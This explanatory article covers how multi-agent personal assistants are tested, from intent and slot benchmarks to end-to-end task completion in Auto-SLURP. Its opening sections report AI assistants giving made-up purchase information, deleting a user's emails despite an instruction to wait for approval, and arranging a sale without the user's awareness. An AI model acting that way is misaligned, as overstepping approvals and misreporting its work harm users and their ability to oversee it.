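# Testing multi-agent personal assistants on finished tasks, not language understanding alone

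## What happens between a request and a finished task?

A personal assistant is software that runs everyday errands for its user, such as checking the weather, sending messages, keeping a calendar and playing music. Older voice assistants matched each command to one of a fixed set of functions. Newer ones run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, and developers connect these models to the user's own accounts. People now use such assistants to get dinner reservations, plan trips and organise crowded inboxes, according to AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). But in internal posts cited in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta staff described the company's assistant, Muse, giving users made-up information about purchases and sending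 them chats that seemed meant for other people.

Either fault can occur even when the assistant understands what the user asked. Understanding is only the first of several steps, and the request "will i need sunscreen this afternoon" can illustrate the rest. It comes from *Auto-SLURP* (Shen and Shen, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for personal assistants.

### From six words to an answer

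The assistant first has to work out what kind of action the user wants, which researchers call the intent. The right intent here is a weather query, although the sentence never mentions weather. The word "sunscreen" could easily lead a system to add an item to a shopping list instead. Even if every later step then ran perfectly, the user's question would go unanswered.

The system must next identify the slots, the named details that the action needs. This request has one slot, the time, and its value is "this afternoon". If the system gets the intent right but drops the slot, it will probably look up the current weather. Ultraviolet (UV) radiation varies through the day, so a user who asks at eight in the morning could get a correct report that the sun is weak but not learn how strong it will be in the afternoon.

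A weather service cannot look up "this afternoon", so some part of the assistant must turn the phrase into a date and a range of hours. To do that, it needs a known date and time to count from. *Multilingual Normalization of Temporal Expressions with Masked Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "yesterday", which becomes 30 April 2022 only if the reader knows that the text dates from 1 May. A language model without a clock may still produce a date. *Build a personal assistant with subagents*, a tutorial from the software company LangChain, turns "next Tuesday at 2pm" into 18 June 2024 in a sample run and into 16 January 2024 in the explanation below it. Both dates are Tuesdays, but the calendar assistant's instructions and tools don't supply today's date.

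The length of the time range also matters. UV radiation is strongest in the four hours around solar noon, which falls between noon and 2 p.m., according to WHO's *Radiation* (2022). An assistant that interprets "this afternoon" as 3 p.m. could miss the afternoon's strongest sun.

The user also left out the place. In one of Shen and Shen's set-ups, the instructions give the current location as New York. With that default, a New Yorker who asks while traveling in Miami gets an accurate forecast for the wrong city. Location also determines the time zone, and afternoon in New York begins three hours before afternoon in Los Angeles, so this step and the previous one depend on each other.

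Once the assistant has the time and place, it picks a service. Shen and Shen's assistant selects a web address from a list that includes a weather server and a general question-answering server. The question-answering server would be a plausible wrong choice here, because it could return sound skin care advice with nothing about today.

The assistant then makes a tool call, a structured request to a program or web service. The program's API (application programming interface) specifies what the request must contain. Google's *Get hourly forecast* documents a service that needs a latitude and a longitude and returns the sky conditions, temperature and UV index for each hour, among other things. The service in Open-Meteo's *Weather Forecast API* returns only the hourly variables listed in the request, so the call must give the UV index's exact name. A misspelt name produces an error message,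 which the assistant can detect. Leaving out the time zone is worse, because the call still succeeds but Open-Meteo labels the hours in Greenwich Mean Time. In summer, the row marked 14:00 then holds the UV index for the hour ending at 10 a.m. in New York.

The last step is the reply. Google's documentation includes a sample forecast for Mountain View, California, at 3 p.m. on 5 February 2025, which gives "Sunny", 12.7 °C and a UV index of 1. WHO recommends sunscreen at an index of 3 or higher and sees no need for protection at 0 to 2, so the answer to the user's question is no for that hour. An assistant that replies only "sunny, 13 degrees" is accurate, but will lead a fair number of people to use sunscreen they don't need.

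### When the task changes something

The sunscreen request is read-only. The assistant looks something up without changing anything, and a user who doubts the answer can ask again. Another request from the same benchmark, "could you please email john saying i'm on leave", changes state. State means the stored facts that a task reads or alters, such as calendar entries, permissions, account balances or the contents of a mailbox. If the address book holds two Johns and the assistant emails a client instead of a colleague, trying again won't unsend the message. Cancelling the wrong meeting can be worse, since nobody may notice until it was due to start.

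Retrying a tool call can be risky. An assistant can safely repeat a weather call that times out, but if an email call times out after the message has left, repeating it sends John a second copy. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting language models to tools, describes labels that tool makers can attach to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether repeating a call is safe. An application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, and is unsafe to call again. The labels are only hints, though, because a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

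Asking first is a sensible protection, and LangChain's tutorial adds a step in which the user can approve, edit or reject an email before it is sent. An approval rule is more fragile when it exists only as an instruction to the model. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts how Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta, told an assistant to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. It deleted emails from her real inbox. By her account, the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software compacted its working record to save space and lost her instruction.

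Permission can also be unclear from the start. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that someone was coming. The sale itself was going well, but while Meta investigated, it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation he had already given.

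The reply also matters more when a task involves a change of state, because it may be all the user sees. The calendar tool in LangChain's tutorial has no calendar behind it. It returns a line of text reporting success, and the assistant then tells the user that the team meeting is scheduled. This is fine in a tutorial, but in real use an assistant could report a booking that was never made. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript, the full record of what a system wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. If a flight-booking assistant says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

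### Model, agent, harness, orchestrator

So far, "the assistant" has referred to several pieces of software. The central one is the model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model has no access to a forecast when it receives the sunscreen question.

An agent is a model with a role, instructions and tools that runs in a loop. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply instead of another call. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a plain language model, which generates text in response to each prompt, from an agent, which decides for itself when to fetch outside information or act on it.

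The software around the model, called the harness, consists of the prompts, the tools, the loop and the error handling. For the sunscreen request, the harness should supply today's date, carry out the weather call and handle a time-out. As Anthropic points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The same model could answer correctly in one harness but get the day wrong in another that doesn't supply the date.

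Although one agent could handle the whole request, Shen and Shen divide it among several: an intent agent for the intent and slots, a time agent, a location agent, a URL agent that picks the service, and a request agent that makes the call. An orchestrator, which Shen and Shen call the manager, is the agent or program that decides which agent acts next. After the intent agent returns "weather query" and "this afternoon", the manager reads the conversation so far and outputs the name of the next agent. It should name the time agent, because the weather server requires a date and hour. If the manager skips ahead to the URL and request agents, the server receives the words "this afternoon" instead.

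Multi-agent frameworks, such as AutoGen and LangGraph, are software libraries for building systems like this. The framework provides the code for passing messages between agents and choosing which agent acts next, and the developer writes the roles and instructions. Good instructions do not guarantee that each agent keeps to its role. Shen and Shen print a log in which the user asks about traffic and the manager calls the location agent, whose only job is to supply a location. The location agent replies that it has no real-time traffic data and suggests checking an app.

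Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a few reasons to accept the added complexity of using several agents. One is to keep irrelevant material out of a model's context, the text it works from, since answers can get worse as that text grows. For example, Google's weather service can return up to 240 hours of forecast with more than a dozen readings for each hour, and a request agent can read all of it and pass on a single UV figure. Separate agents can also work in parallel, which helps when a task has independent parts, such as comparing flights and searching for hotels. Finally, an agent with a handful of tools and narrow instructions may choose tools better than one with twenty or more from unrelated fields.

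Dividing a request among agents takes more computation, adds places where the request can go wrong, and allows details to be lost or invented at a handoff. In LangChain's tutorial, the user asks for a team standup tomorrow at nine, and the orchestrator tells the calendar agent to schedule one "with Alice and Bob", who aren't mentioned in the printed request. This may be only an editing mistake, but a bad handoff would look the same. Anthropic advises against splitting consecutive phases of the same piece of work between agents, because the phases share too much context. By that standard, the sunscreen request is a poor candidate for a team of agents, because nearly every step needs the result of the previous one.

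### Five abilities and two kinds of test

An assistant needs five abilities to get from a request to a finished task, whether one agent supplies them or six. The sunscreen question requires some of these abilities more than others, so the table also includes the email to John.

| Ability | "will i need sunscreen this afternoon" | "could you please email john saying i'm on leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Recognise a weather query and its time slot | Recognise an email, its recipient and its content |
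| Orchestration | Settle time and place before calling the service | Find John's address before sending |
| API use | Request the UV index for the right hours and coordinates | Make one valid call with a real address |
| State management | Read the user's current location; change nothing | Send exactly one message, to the right John |
| Reply | Say whether to wear sunscreen | Confirm what went out, or admit that nothing did |

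A tester can examine these abilities separately or all at once. Component evaluation scores one step alone. For example, the tester gives the intent agent the sunscreen sentence and compares its output with a label that a person wrote beforehand. In end-to-end evaluation, the tester gives the request to the whole system and scores whether it finished the user's task. A system's task completion rate is the share of requests it finishes correctly. Guan and colleagues organise their survey of evaluation methods similarly, covering the user's whole experience first and then parts such as tool use, memory and planning.

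An assistant can often fail to finish tasks even when each of its components scores well. Suppose each of the seven steps in the sunscreen request (intent, slot, time, place, service, call, reply) succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Real success rates will be higher or lower than this, because an early mistake can cause others and a later agent can sometimes repair one, as when Shen and Shen's URL agent correctly interprets a badly formatted intent. An assistant that identified the intent and slots correctly but read the forecast in the wrong time zone would still get a perfect score on a test of intents and slots alone.

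End-to-end evaluation does not by itself show which step caused a failure, and an assistant can pass by luck. If the UV index stays below 3 all day, an assistant that looks up the index for ten in the morning instead of the afternoon will still correctly tell its user to leave the sunscreen at home. To detect the fault, the tester needs a day on which morning and afternoon call for different answers.

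## What do intent-and-slot benchmarks measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers were scoring intents and slots long before anyone built an assistant from a large language model. The best-known collection, ATIS (Airline Travel Information System), dates from 1990, and papers were still reporting results on it in 2026. ATIS and its successors are component tests. Each is a list of sentences labeled with the correct intent and slots, and the system being tested doesn't carry out the requests, such as booking a flight or playing music.

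### Four collections of labelled requests

FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022), in *MASSIVE*, give these sizes for ATIS, for two later English collections called SNIPS and SLURP, and for their own multilingual one:

| Benchmark | Year | Subject | Sentences | Intents | Slot types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 1990 | Air travel | 5,871 | 26 | 129 |
| SNIPS | 2018 | Smart home and music | 14,484 | 7 | 53 |
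| SLURP | 2020 | Home assistant, 18 domains | 16,521 | 60 | 55 |
| MASSIVE | 2022 | The same 18 domains in 51 languages | 19,521 per language | 60 | 55 |

ATIS is narrow and lopsided. Rodrigues and Vas note in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) that about 71% of its 893 test sentences have the intent "flight". A program that answered "flight" every time would get about 71% of the intents right.

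SNIPS came from a Paris company of the same name. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes voice software that runs on the small chips in household devices. The company collected no personal data from its users, so it developed a way to generate training sentences instead.

*SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020) uses requests written for a home robot. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote them in response to 200 prompts such as "How would you ask for the time?" Annotators labeled each request with a scenario and an action, which together make up the intent, and with entities, which are the slots. For "Make a calendar entry for brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson", the intent is to create a calendar entry, and the slots are an event name (brunch), a date (Saturday), a time of day (morning) and a person (Aaronson).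 The team also recorded about 58 hours of audio from 177 speakers reading requests aloud.

A team at Amazon created MASSIVE by paying professional translators to translate SLURP into 50 more languages. The translators could also adapt details, for example by replacing a song with one that people in their region would know.

### Scoring "play kari jobe for me"

One SLURP request asks for music by the singer Kari Jobe. Its intent is play_music, and its only slot is artist_name, with the value "kari jobe". Three measures are standard for intent-and-slot benchmarks.

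Intent accuracy is the share of sentences for which the system predicts the right intent.

Slot F1 penalizes both incorrect and missed slots. Let TP be the number of predicted slots that match the answer key, FP the number that don't, and FN the number of slots in the key that the system missed. Then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which runs from 0 to 1. A slot matches only if its name and exact words are both right. Testers usually total the counts over the whole test set before computing F1, so a sentence with four slots weighs more than a sentence with one.

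Exact match is the share of sentences with the right intent and every slot right.

Suppose a system returns play_music and "kari jobe". TP is 1, FP and FN are 0, and all three scores are perfect. If the system misplaces the slot boundary and returns only "kari", the intent is still right. But the predicted slot isn't in the key, so FP is 1, and the key's slot wasn't predicted, so FN is 1. F1 is 0 / (0 + 1 + 1) = 0, and exact match is also 0.

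A system that returned "kari jobe for me" or "taylor swift" would also score zero. Most music services would probably find the right singer from "kari jobe for me", but a search for "kari" might turn up someone else, and "taylor swift" names the wrong singer.

Bastianelli and colleagues proposed a more lenient measure, SLU-F1, because speech recognisers often get a name slightly wrong. If the slot label is right, the prediction counts as a match, and the scorer adds the word distance between the predicted and correct values to both the false positives and the false negatives. "Kari" is missing one of the correct name's two words, so the distance is 0.5 and the F1 is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.67.

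| Artist returned | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Exact match | F1 with partial credit for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kari jobe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| kari | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| kari jobe for me | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| taylor swift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A word-by-word comparison penalizes two extra words as much as two wrong ones. SLU-F1 also compares the strings letter by letter, so it scores the last two rows differently. But even a careful text comparison only roughly indicates what the user will hear.

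### How high the scores went

By 2010 researchers were already asking what was left to learn from ATIS. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) compares several generations of neural networks on the older collections. A simple convolutional network got 82.3% of ATIS intents right, and BERT, a language model from 2018, got 97.2%. On SNIPS the simple network got 97.1%, which left little room for improvement, and BERT got 98.3%.

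SLURP was harder. One system that had scored 97.4% on SNIPS got 82.3% of SLURP's intents right, even with perfect transcripts. The best system Bastianelli and colleagues tried reached 84.8%, with a slot F1 of 78.2 out of 100.

Exact match is always the lowest of the accuracies, because one wrong slot makes the whole sentence count as wrong. FitzGerald and colleagues trained a multilingual model, mT5, on MASSIVE and got 85.3% of intents right on average, a slot F1 of 76.8 and an exact match of 66.6%. The gap widens when a sentence contains several requests. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) collects results on MixATIS, a version of ATIS with such sentences. A trained Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 96.1% on intents and 90.3 on slots there, but got 64.3% of sentences entirely right.

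Some high scores partly reflect how the data was made. In MASSIVE, Thai had the highest slot F1 of any language, at 86.8. Thai doesn't require spaces between words, and FitzGerald and colleagues point out that the spaces in the test sentences tended to fall around the slots. The model could learn from those spaces where a slot began and ended.

Recent language models do not always beat the older systems. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the list of ATIS intents but no examples, and it got 84.1% right. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on ATIS, got 95.9%, and a classifier that only weighs words and word pairs got 95.2%. Part of the gap comes from the answer key. ATIS has compound intents such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often returned a sensible combination that wasn't on the official list. On CLINC150, a collection with 150 intents,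 Claude again had no training examples but scored about the same as RoBERTa (88.5% against 89.1%).

A trained classifier's score also applies only to the list of intents it was trained on. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on one of them. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it had no way to output the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on both. For an assistant that gains new functions every month, handling new intents matters more than a twelve-point difference on ATIS.

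*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely downloadable models with at most 9 billion parameters. On SNIPS, 32 of them scored above 80%, including BLOOM-7B, which got 91.4% there but averaged about 21% across the wider set of tests. SNIPS therefore no longer separates good models from poor ones. On 500 English requests from MASSIVE, the best model got 71.8%. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was labeling a play_music request as music_query, so a user who asked for Kari Jobe might get facts about her instead of her songs. One model scored zero because it used up its allowance of 20 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning before giving an answer.

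Filling slots remains harder than identifying intents. On *INJONGO* (2025), a collection in 16 African languages and English, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores much lower on slots than on intents, including in English. Speech recognition errors make slot filling harder still, but training can help. In *Speech-based Slot Filling using Large Language Models* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter model trained to cope with these errors and supplied with outside knowledge beat a fully trained older model on SLURP by 6.7 points of SLU-F1 when training data was scarce. All of these models are small or ageing, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants of late 2026.

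### What a perfect score leaves out

Even if a system labels the brunch request perfectly, an assistant still needs the date of that Saturday, a start time, a length and the right calendar to create the entry. It also has to decide which Aaronson the user means and whether to send him an invitation. The labels include none of this, so a system could label every request in SLURP correctly without working out any of it.

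The gaps fall into five groups:

- Details that aren't names of things. SLURP's slots cover the entities in a sentence and little else. For "could you please email john saying i'm on leave", the original key has one slot, the person John. An assistant could score 100% and send John a blank email, which is why Shen and Shen relabelled the slots before they used the data.
- Default values. "Play kari jobe for me" leaves open which songs, in what order, at what volume and on which speaker.
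- The choice of service. A user may have two music apps and pay for only one.
- The resulting state. The key has no entry for what should be playing afterwards, or for whether the new music should replace the current queue or join the end of it.
- The reply. If the service is down, the assistant should admit it. An assistant that cheerfully announces the music in a silent room loses no marks.

If every test sentence in a benchmark fits a listed intent, the benchmark also cannot show whether a system declines requests it cannot handle. CLINC150, unlike most benchmarks, includes 1,000 test sentences that fit none of its intents. Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa recognised 58.1% of these as fitting none, and Claude 85.6%. A real assistant that missed such a request could carry out a command the user never gave.

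These gaps are hard to fill afterwards because of how the data was collected. Workers wrote SLURP's requests in response to prompts, and the people who recorded them read them from a tablet. None of them wanted the requests carried out, so there was no goal to check the result against.

### From step scores to finished tasks

The usual argument against relying on component scores is that success rates multiply across steps, as they did in the sunscreen request. If each of five independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per step, the chain succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a five-point drop at each step lowers the final rate by 18 points.

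The arithmetic is right, but it makes the strong assumption that steps fail independently. Requests that are hard at one step tend to be hard at others. If the same 5% of requests failed at all five steps, the assistant would complete the other 95% without an error. If no request failed at more than one step, it would complete only 75% without an error. Five scores of 95% could therefore mean that anywhere from 75% to 95% of runs are error-free. At 90% per step, the range is 50% to 90%.

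Even this range covers only flawless runs, and a task can succeed despite an error along the way if a later step still works with the faulty input. For example, in the best spoken system that Bastianelli and colleagues built for SLURP, the speech recogniser got roughly one word in six wrong. Yet intent accuracy fell only from 84.8% on perfect transcripts to 78.3% on the recogniser's output, since a misheard word often doesn't affect which kind of action the user wants. Slot F1 fell further, from 78.2 to 64.2, because a slot depends on particular words.

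Later steps can also make an early mistake worse. In one of SLURP's examples, "Aaronson" comes out as "Aron's son". A strict calendar service would find no such contact and return an error, and the assistant could then ask the user. A service that accepts approximate matches would pick the closest name in the address book and send the invitation to the wrong person, such as Aaron Simmons.

So multiplying step scores is a useful warning that errors can compound across steps, but it predicts the share of finished tasks poorly. Testing how well component scores predict finished tasks requires running the components together and counting the tasks they complete.

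### Sixteen dialogue systems, tested whole

Dialogue-system researchers faced this problem well before language models. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) identifies PARADISE (Walker and colleagues, 1997) as the first widely accepted evaluation scheme. PARADISE estimates user satisfaction from whether the system accomplished the task and how much of a burden the conversation placed on the user.

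MultiWOZ, from 2018, brought task scores to a large shared collection of 10,438 written conversations about topics such as restaurants, trains and tourist attractions. Its inform rate is the share of cases in which the system offers something that fits the user's wishes, such as a cheap restaurant in the centre. Its success rate also requires the system to give the details the user asked for, such as the phone number. Researchers often computed both rates on recorded conversations, one turn at a time, so the results weren't true task completion rates. The model under test received the user's real words and a correct record of everything so far, so a mistake in the second turn could not affect the third.

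Takanobu and colleagues assembled 16 complete systems from published parts. Four were pipelines with separate components for understanding the user, tracking what the user had asked for, choosing the next action and wording the reply. Ten merged some of these steps, and two used a single model from start to finish. A program simulating a user then talked to each system, using the same 1,000 goals. A conversation counted as a success only if, within 20 turns, the system offered something that met every constraint and supplied every requested detail.

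They had also scored the components separately, which allows a direct comparison. Within each group below, only the component named in the first column changes:

| Component and its own measure | Model | Score alone | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (F1) | BERT | 86.2 | 80.9% |
| | MILU | 83.3 | 77.6% |
| Tracking the request (accuracy) | COMER | 48.8 | 17.3% |
| | TRADE | 48.6 | 22.4% |
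| | SUMBT | 46.7 | 27.8% |
| | MDBT | 15.6 | 18.8% |
| Wording the reply (BLEU) | SCLSTM | 51.6 | 43.0% |
| | Retrieval | 33.1 | 80.9% |

The better language-understanding component made the better system, but the three most accurate trackers ranked in reverse order on finished tasks. The most accurate tracker also finished fewer tasks than one with a third of its accuracy. Takanobu and colleagues suspect errors in the answer key, and found that the trackers recorded a user's constraints but dropped the intent. When a user only wanted to confirm the time of a booking, there was no new constraint to record, so the next component had nothing to act on. The accuracy scores didn't measure this failure because the answer key also left out intent.

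Reply generation shows the largest reversal between benchmark scores and finished tasks. BLEU measures how closely a text resembles a reference text, and SCLSTM, a model that writes its own sentences, scored far higher on it than a program that retrieves suitable sentences from the data. But with SCLSTM, the share of finished tasks fell by almost half. SCLSTM sometimes left out or repeated a detail, and a user who wants to call can't do so if the reply omits the phone number. Such errors affected only about 3% of slots, though, which seems too few to explain so large a fall. The simulated user may have caused some of the failures, since it had to interpret each reply with an imperfect model of its own.

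Component scores predicted task completion better when they measured something close to the task. Three of the merged models chose an action and worded the reply in one step. Their success rates on recorded conversations were 61.0%, 68.9% and 79.2%. In complete systems, they finished 19.2%, 34.3% and 47.7% of tasks. The scores on recorded conversations ranked the three models correctly but greatly overestimated how many tasks they would finish.

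The same experiment allows a rough check of whether success rates multiply across domains. Takanobu and colleagues ran nine of the systems on 100 goals each with one, two or three domains, such as a restaurant and then a train. The best pipeline finished 87% of the one-domain goals, 78% of the two-domain goals and 69% of the three-domain goals. If the domains were independent and equally hard, 87% for one would imply 76% for two and 66% for three, close to the actual results. One of the single-model systems fell from 65% to 34% to 12%, below the 42% and 27% that the same assumptions predict. Another system finished 55%, 59% and 0%. Its three-domain conversations averaged 19.3 turns, so it was probably running into the 20-turn limit.

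The systems succeeded less often with human users than with the simulator. For five of the systems, 100 people each held a conversation and judged whether it had succeeded. The best pipeline still ranked first, but its success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%. Another system fell from 40.4% to 14%. The system that ranked last of the five in simulation, at 27.8%, ranked second with people, at 27%, although with samples of this size its lead over the next two (23% each) could be luck. Takanobu and colleagues conclude that simulation is good enough for early development. That seems fair for identifying a clear winner but optimistic for ranking the rest.

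These systems date from 2020, and their parts passed each other rigid codes. A language model can often work out what a badly formatted message was supposed to mean, so errors may spread differently in a modern assistant. But with any technology, there is a mismatch between a component's score and its usefulness whenever the answer key leaves out something the next step needs.

### The case for component tests

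Component tests take very little time or money. Rodrigues and Vas report that RoBERTa needs 2.4 milliseconds per request, so it would get through the ATIS test set in about two seconds. Claude takes about a second per request and costs 25 cents per thousand requests, so the same test would take about 15 minutes and cost less than 25 cents. By contrast, Takanobu and colleagues needed 100 people to test each complete system.

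Intent-and-slot benchmarks are also easy to repeat, because a tester does not have to build a calendar, reset a mailbox or depend on a weather service returning the same data as yesterday. The tester can run two systems on the same thousands of sentences, which makes small differences between them measurable.

Most importantly, intent-and-slot benchmarks help developers locate faults. When half of a group of models confuse playing music with asking about it, a developer knows to define those two intents more clearly. Rodrigues and Vas isolated another weakness by adding noise to 120 spoken requests and running the speech recogniser's transcripts through two classifiers. At the loudest setting, the word-weighing classifier's score fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, and Claude's from 98.3% to 92.5%. In an end-to-end test, these failures would be hard to separate from those caused by missing defaults,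 wrong services and time-outs.

The argument against relying on component tests is that a fault is worth fixing only if it harms users, and these tests can't show whether it does. Choosing a reply generator by its BLEU score, for example, would have nearly halved the number of finished tasks. Takanobu and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new component inside a complete system. Testers can also make component tests more realistic by giving each component the flawed input it will actually receive, as Bastianelli and colleagues did when they ran their language understanding systems on a speech recogniser's transcripts.

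Component tests and end-to-end tests work best together. A component test helps identify which part to change, and an end-to-end test then shows whether the change helped. For example, Shen and Shen fine-tuned the intent agent in their assistant and found that the assistant completed more requests.

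## How does Auto-SLURP test a multi-agent framework, and which did best?

Auto-SLURP runs the same personal assistant in several multi-agent frameworks and counts how many requests each version finishes. Shen and Shen took the requests from SLURP, built servers to receive the assistant's commands, and tested four frameworks: CamelAI, LangGraph, AutoGen and AgentLite. AgentLite had the highest score in every run, but it always finished fewer than half of the requests.

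Shen and Shen first posted the work as a preprint in April 2025, with results for one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The version published in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, adds a second model, a test set ten times as large, speed measurements and a comparison with human judgement. Only this version reports that software bugs lowered one framework's score.

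### From labels to commands

Shen and Shen kept SLURP's requests and their intents but rewrote the slots, so that each label holds everything a server needs. For "could you please email john saying i'm on leave", the change looks like this:

| Version | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| SLURP | email_sendemail | person: john |
| Auto-SLURP | email_sendemail | to_person: john; content: i'm on leave |

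The new label supplies the missing message and marks John as the recipient, which helps when a request mentions both a sender and a recipient.

The relabelling added seven slots. In the table below, the restaurant and the boss are made-up examples.

| New slot | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| content | The text of an email, or what the user wants to look up | "i'm on leave" |
| descriptor | An extra condition in the request | "cheap", in a search for a restaurant |
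| to_person, from_person | The recipient or sender of an email | "john" |
| to_relation, from_relation | The recipient's or sender's relationship to the user | "my boss" |
| setting | A change to the mode or state of a device | "eco mode" |

A few rules keep the labels consistent. Search conditions go under "descriptor" in every domain except general question answering, where what the user wants to find out goes under "content". Email requests use "to" and "from" slots in place of SLURP's generic "person" and "relation". Modes of household devices, such as a night mode, go under "setting". The new slots also suit language models, which write out an answer instead of picking it from a fixed list.

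The benchmark has 1,000 training requests and 100 test requests, chosen at random from SLURP's training and test sets respectively. The frameworks need no training, but a developer can use the training requests to improve an agent, as Shen and Shen later did with the intent agent.

The training requests fall into 23 domains, such as calendars, music and transport. Each domain has its own simulated server, a program that accepts commands and responds to them without controlling a real calendar or lamp. Some servers also call real services for searches, weather and news.

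The 100 test requests are spread very unevenly across 18 domains. Calendars account for 17 requests, household devices for 12, music for 10 and general questions for 9. Eight domains have three requests or fewer. Cooking, social media and takeaway food have one each, so an assistant that failed every takeaway request would lose only one point.

### A traffic question, step by step

Each framework runs the same assistant, with its manager and five specialist agents. A user's question, "what is the traffic like right now", shows how the agents should work together and how two of the frameworks handled the question incorrectly.

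The manager has instructions to call the intent agent first. That agent has a list of intents and a worked example, in which "set the alarm to two pm" becomes the intent alarm_set with the time "two pm". For the traffic question, it should return transport_traffic and the time "right now".

Because the result contains a time, the manager should next call the time agent. In AutoGen, this agent can call a function to get today's date, and it must write times in the form 10:00. If the request has no date or time, the agent can skip this step. The location agent does the same job for places. The URL agent then chooses the right server's address, and the request agent sends the command.

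CamelAI and AgentLite answered the traffic question correctly. AutoGen sent the command to the right server but left the time as "right now", and the server replied "time format not right". That reply came in a message with the status code "SUCCESS", which evidently meant only that the server had received the command. A grader that checked only the status code would have passed this run, even though the user got no traffic information. LangGraph failed when its location agent tried to answer the question itself, as described earlier.

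A run continues after an error like these and is graded only at the end, so later agents have a chance to repair earlier mistakes. A run that recovers counts in full. The score is the task completion rate, which Shen and Shen call the successful execution rate, and an automatic tool computes it for all four frameworks.

A run is judged on the reply as well as the command, so it fails if the request agent fetches the right data but gives the user a wrong answer. The assistant can't ask questions. LangGraph's manager has instructions to finish the task even if the server requests more information.

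### The scores

The four frameworks coordinate agents in different ways. CamelAI has agents cooperate by playing roles. AutoGen, from Microsoft, organises work as a conversation that can include language models, tools and people. LangGraph lets a developer define the assistant as a graph with loops, so control returns to the manager after each specialist finishes. AgentLite is a small library for trying out different ways of reasoning.

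Shen and Shen ran each of them with GPT-4 and with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They passed over DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, because its long reasoning added noise. They then repeated the DeepSeek-V3 runs on 1,000 test requests. The completion rates were:

| Framework | GPT-4, 100 requests | DeepSeek-V3, 100 requests | DeepSeek-V3, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
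| AgentLite | 46% | 47% | 45.9% |
| AutoGen | 44% | 36% | 42.0% |
| CamelAI | 21% | 39% | 36.4% |
| LangGraph | 32% | 32% | 23.2% |

AgentLite's scores barely changed between the runs, while the other frameworks' scores depended much more on the model and the sample. Switching from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 raised CamelAI's score by 18 points and lowered AutoGen's by 8, so a developer choosing between those two would have picked a different one depending on the model.

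The order looks different by cost and speed:

| Framework | GPT-4, US dollars per request | DeepSeek-V3, yuan per request | DeepSeek-V3, seconds per request | Types of model supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLite | 0.55 | 0.11 | 31 | 1 |
| AutoGen | 0.80 | 0.12 | 45 | 8 |
| CamelAI | 0.52 | 0.05 | 57 | 20 |
| LangGraph | 0.14 | 0.05 | 14 | 24 |

These figures would be hard to accept in a product. With AutoGen and GPT-4, a user would pay 80 cents for a request to set an alarm, and the request would probably fail. At about seven yuan to the dollar, DeepSeek-V3 cost between a twentieth and a seventieth as much, depending on the framework. But even LangGraph, the fastest, took 14 seconds per request, and CamelAI took almost a minute. Shen and Shen attribute CamelAI's slowness to its "worker nodes", which each contain several specialised agents and so add steps.

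Dividing the cost of a request by the completion rate gives the cost of each finished task. With GPT-4 this is about $0.44 for LangGraph, $1.20 for AgentLite, $1.82 for AutoGen and $2.48 for CamelAI. LangGraph was easily the best value, even though it failed two-thirds of the time. But this measure overstates its value because it ignores the consequences of failure. A user can't simply repeat a request until it works. The runs used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so a second attempt would probably fail in the same way. A failed email request may also have already sent a message to the wrong person.

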